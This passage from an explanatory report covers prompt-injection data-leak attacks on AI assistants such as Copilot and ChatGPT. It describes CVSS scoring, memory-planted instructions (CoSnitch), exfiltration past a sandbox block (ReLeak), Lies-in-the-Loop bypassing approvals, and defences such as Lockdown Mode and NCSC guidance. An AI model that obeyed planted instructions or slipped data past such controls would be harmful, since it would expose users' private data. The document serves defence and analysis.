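The second measures how easily someone can carry out the attack:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*.

The three numbers after 8.22 are the values for an attack that works over the internet, faces no special obstacles and needs no account. *U* is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from the user and 0.62 if it does. The second part is then 3.89 or 2.84, and the totals from these rounded figures are 7.49 and 6.44. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the scores are 7.5 and 6.5.

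The employee had to click a link, so the score of 6.5 fits the published attack better. News reports differ on which of the two scores the National Vulnerability Database gave, possibly because its entry changed between reports.

Neither score measures how many people use the product or how much damage a particular company would suffer. The rating for harm to confidentiality is already at its maximum, so a flaw that exposes one login code can score the same as one that exposes every mailbox. Microsoft also published a score of 5.7, adjusted because a fix existed and nobody had shown that working attack code was in circulation.

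News reports can add to the confusion. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported SearchLeak's rating as "10/10 critical" and told readers to patch at once, but no published CVSS score was 10 and customers had nothing to patch. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) used a headline for ReLeak that referred to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, although the known attacks were researchers' demonstrations.

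### Fixes that customers can't inspect

Because Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, customers have no new version to look for or compare with an older one. In its record of the flaw, Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the problem, that users don't need to do anything, and that the record exists for transparency. The record doesn't describe what changed.

Public vulnerability databases were designed for software that customers install, and they handle fixes made on a vendor's own servers badly. Positive Technologies lists no affected version of Copilot and reports no information about a newer version with a fix, so an administrator could think the flaw is still open. The best outside check is for the person who found the flaw to repeat the attack, as happened with RovoBlast, though this shows only that the old attack no longer works.

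Customers may also wait months without knowing that anything is wrong. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025 and that Microsoft patched and disclosed it on August 18, 2026. The same process took from August 2025 to January 2026 for Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Secrecy during that time keeps criminals from learning of the flaw, but it also means customers don't know to disconnect their data as a precaution.

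Users may still have some cleaning up to do after a vendor fixes a flaw on its servers. CoSnitch could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they remained even after users changed their passwords or switched devices. According to UNU, the only reliable way to remove these instructions is to review and reset Copilot's memory settings, which few users do.

Users also can't rely on documentation to know whether a safeguard works. AIAIAI.FYI notes that one ReLeak attack got data out despite a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised companies to watch for Copilot search links with suspicious contents and for unusual requests to Bing's image service. It also advised them to let Copilot index less material, which would limit the damage from any future flaw.

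### Do people refuse suspicious requests?

Many vendors ask the user to approve risky actions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which has the best data on whether people refuse, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

With that many testers, chance alone would move the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies elsewhere. Paid testers may be less careful than people with their own files at stake, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automatic alternative was better. But a request that leaks data often looks harmless, like one more web address or a message about the task, so people might refuse even less often than the testers did.

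OpenAI argues that frequent warnings train people to click through them. It gives no measurements, but arithmetic makes the argument plausible. If an employee gets 50 approval requests a day for 250 working days, and one of them comes from an attacker, approving everything without reading would be the right choice 12,499 times out of 12,500. The employee would save a lot of time and learn that the requests are safe. The refusal rate in Anthropic's study can't confirm this explanation, since testers may also have trusted the agent or failed to understand the command.

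Requests for approval are more useful when they are rare and show what is at stake, as ChatGPT's link warning does by displaying the address. Antigravity's warning is less useful because, as the security company Mindgard points out, users must declare a project trusted before they can use any of the editor's main functions. The warning therefore serves mainly as a record that the vendor warned them.

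Even a user who reads approval requests carefully can approve a harmful action. Checkmarx has demonstrated an attack it calls Lies-in-the-Loop, which gets past the human approval meant to stop agents from running harmful code. And in many of the leaks described earlier, including ShadowLeak and the Copilot Cowork leak, users received no approval request.

### Disconnecting data and keeping the internet off

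A user can instead remove one of the conditions for a leak before starting a task. Nora could have disconnected her mailbox and typed in her budget. The reviewer might still have obtained that figure, but nothing else from her mailbox. This protects her only if she remembers to do it each time, and it removes much of the reason to use an assistant that can search her mail.

Agents still need access to some private data, especially coding agents that use passwords and keys to test a program. Willison recommends giving them credentials only for accounts that don't run live services and that have strict spending limits. A thief who stole a key could then do little with it.

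OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets developers decide whether it may use the network, which domains it may contact and what types of request it may send. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that network access and a few other settings now carry an "Elevated Risk" label and a description of what changes when the user turns them on. OpenAI says it will remove a label once its protections are good enough for general use. By adding the labels, OpenAI concedes that some of these risks aren't yet under control, but it leaves users to decide whether to accept them.

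### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a setting that turns off many of the channels through which ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026, for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where an administrator assigns it to chosen employees. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. On June 4, OpenAI began offering it to people with personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

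OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists these effects:

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Users can't give it network access |
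| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, personal and small-business accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, larger organisations | Administrators choose which apps and actions remain |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

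Reading stored pages prevents the kind of leak that Nora suffered, because ChatGPT makes no live request for the reviewer's server to log. ShadowLeak wouldn't work either, since it relied on Deep Research. Neither limit requires the user to spot an attack. But planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

The largest remaining gap is in connected apps at bigger organisations. If an administrator lets ChatGPT post to a service that strangers can read, data could leak as it did through GitHub's MCP server. OpenAI therefore advises against letting ChatGPT change anything in an app unless the administrator is sure an attacker couldn't see the result. It also advises against reading from untrusted apps. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can still bring in the private data that an attacker wants.

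People with personal or small-business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. That makes the mode practical for people who occasionally need live web access, but they will be most tempted to turn it off when a task fails, which may be when the mode has blocked something. OpenAI doesn't promise that the mode stops every leak, and lists apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

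Lockdown Mode protects people who handle confidential files better than a long series of approvals does. But it removes Deep Research and agents that act on websites, so it doesn't suit people who mainly want those features.

### What national agencies recommend

Government guidance is stricter than most vendors' advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. It also warns against giving them broad access. Vendors sell assistants that can search an executive's whole mailbox, a use that would probably not meet these recommendations.

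The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. But designers can also choose badly, as Copilot Cowork did when it exempted messages to its own user from approval.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It followed several incidents in which agents had done things nobody had authorised, so it covers more than planted instructions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC advises organisations to:

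- run agents in a sandbox that blocks network connections by default and permits only the necessary ones
- use a proxy, software that handles the agent's connections, to require manual approval for anything outside the agreed limits
- give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, preferably without letting the agent see them
- keep protected logs of what the agent does, and be able to cut it off immediately

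Under this arrangement, routine connections need no human approval, so a request to approve an unusual one is more likely to get attention. The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own computers. It suggests that organisations run experiments during office hours, when people can watch, before letting agents work overnight.

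Most of this is for organisations that build or host their own agents. A person using a ready-made assistant can't add a proxy to the provider's servers, and a company that buys one may get only the settings and logs the vendor offers.

David C of the NCSC advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early failures could reveal it. However, the victim won't see those failures if the attacker rehearses on their own account, as an attacker could have done with ShadowLeak.
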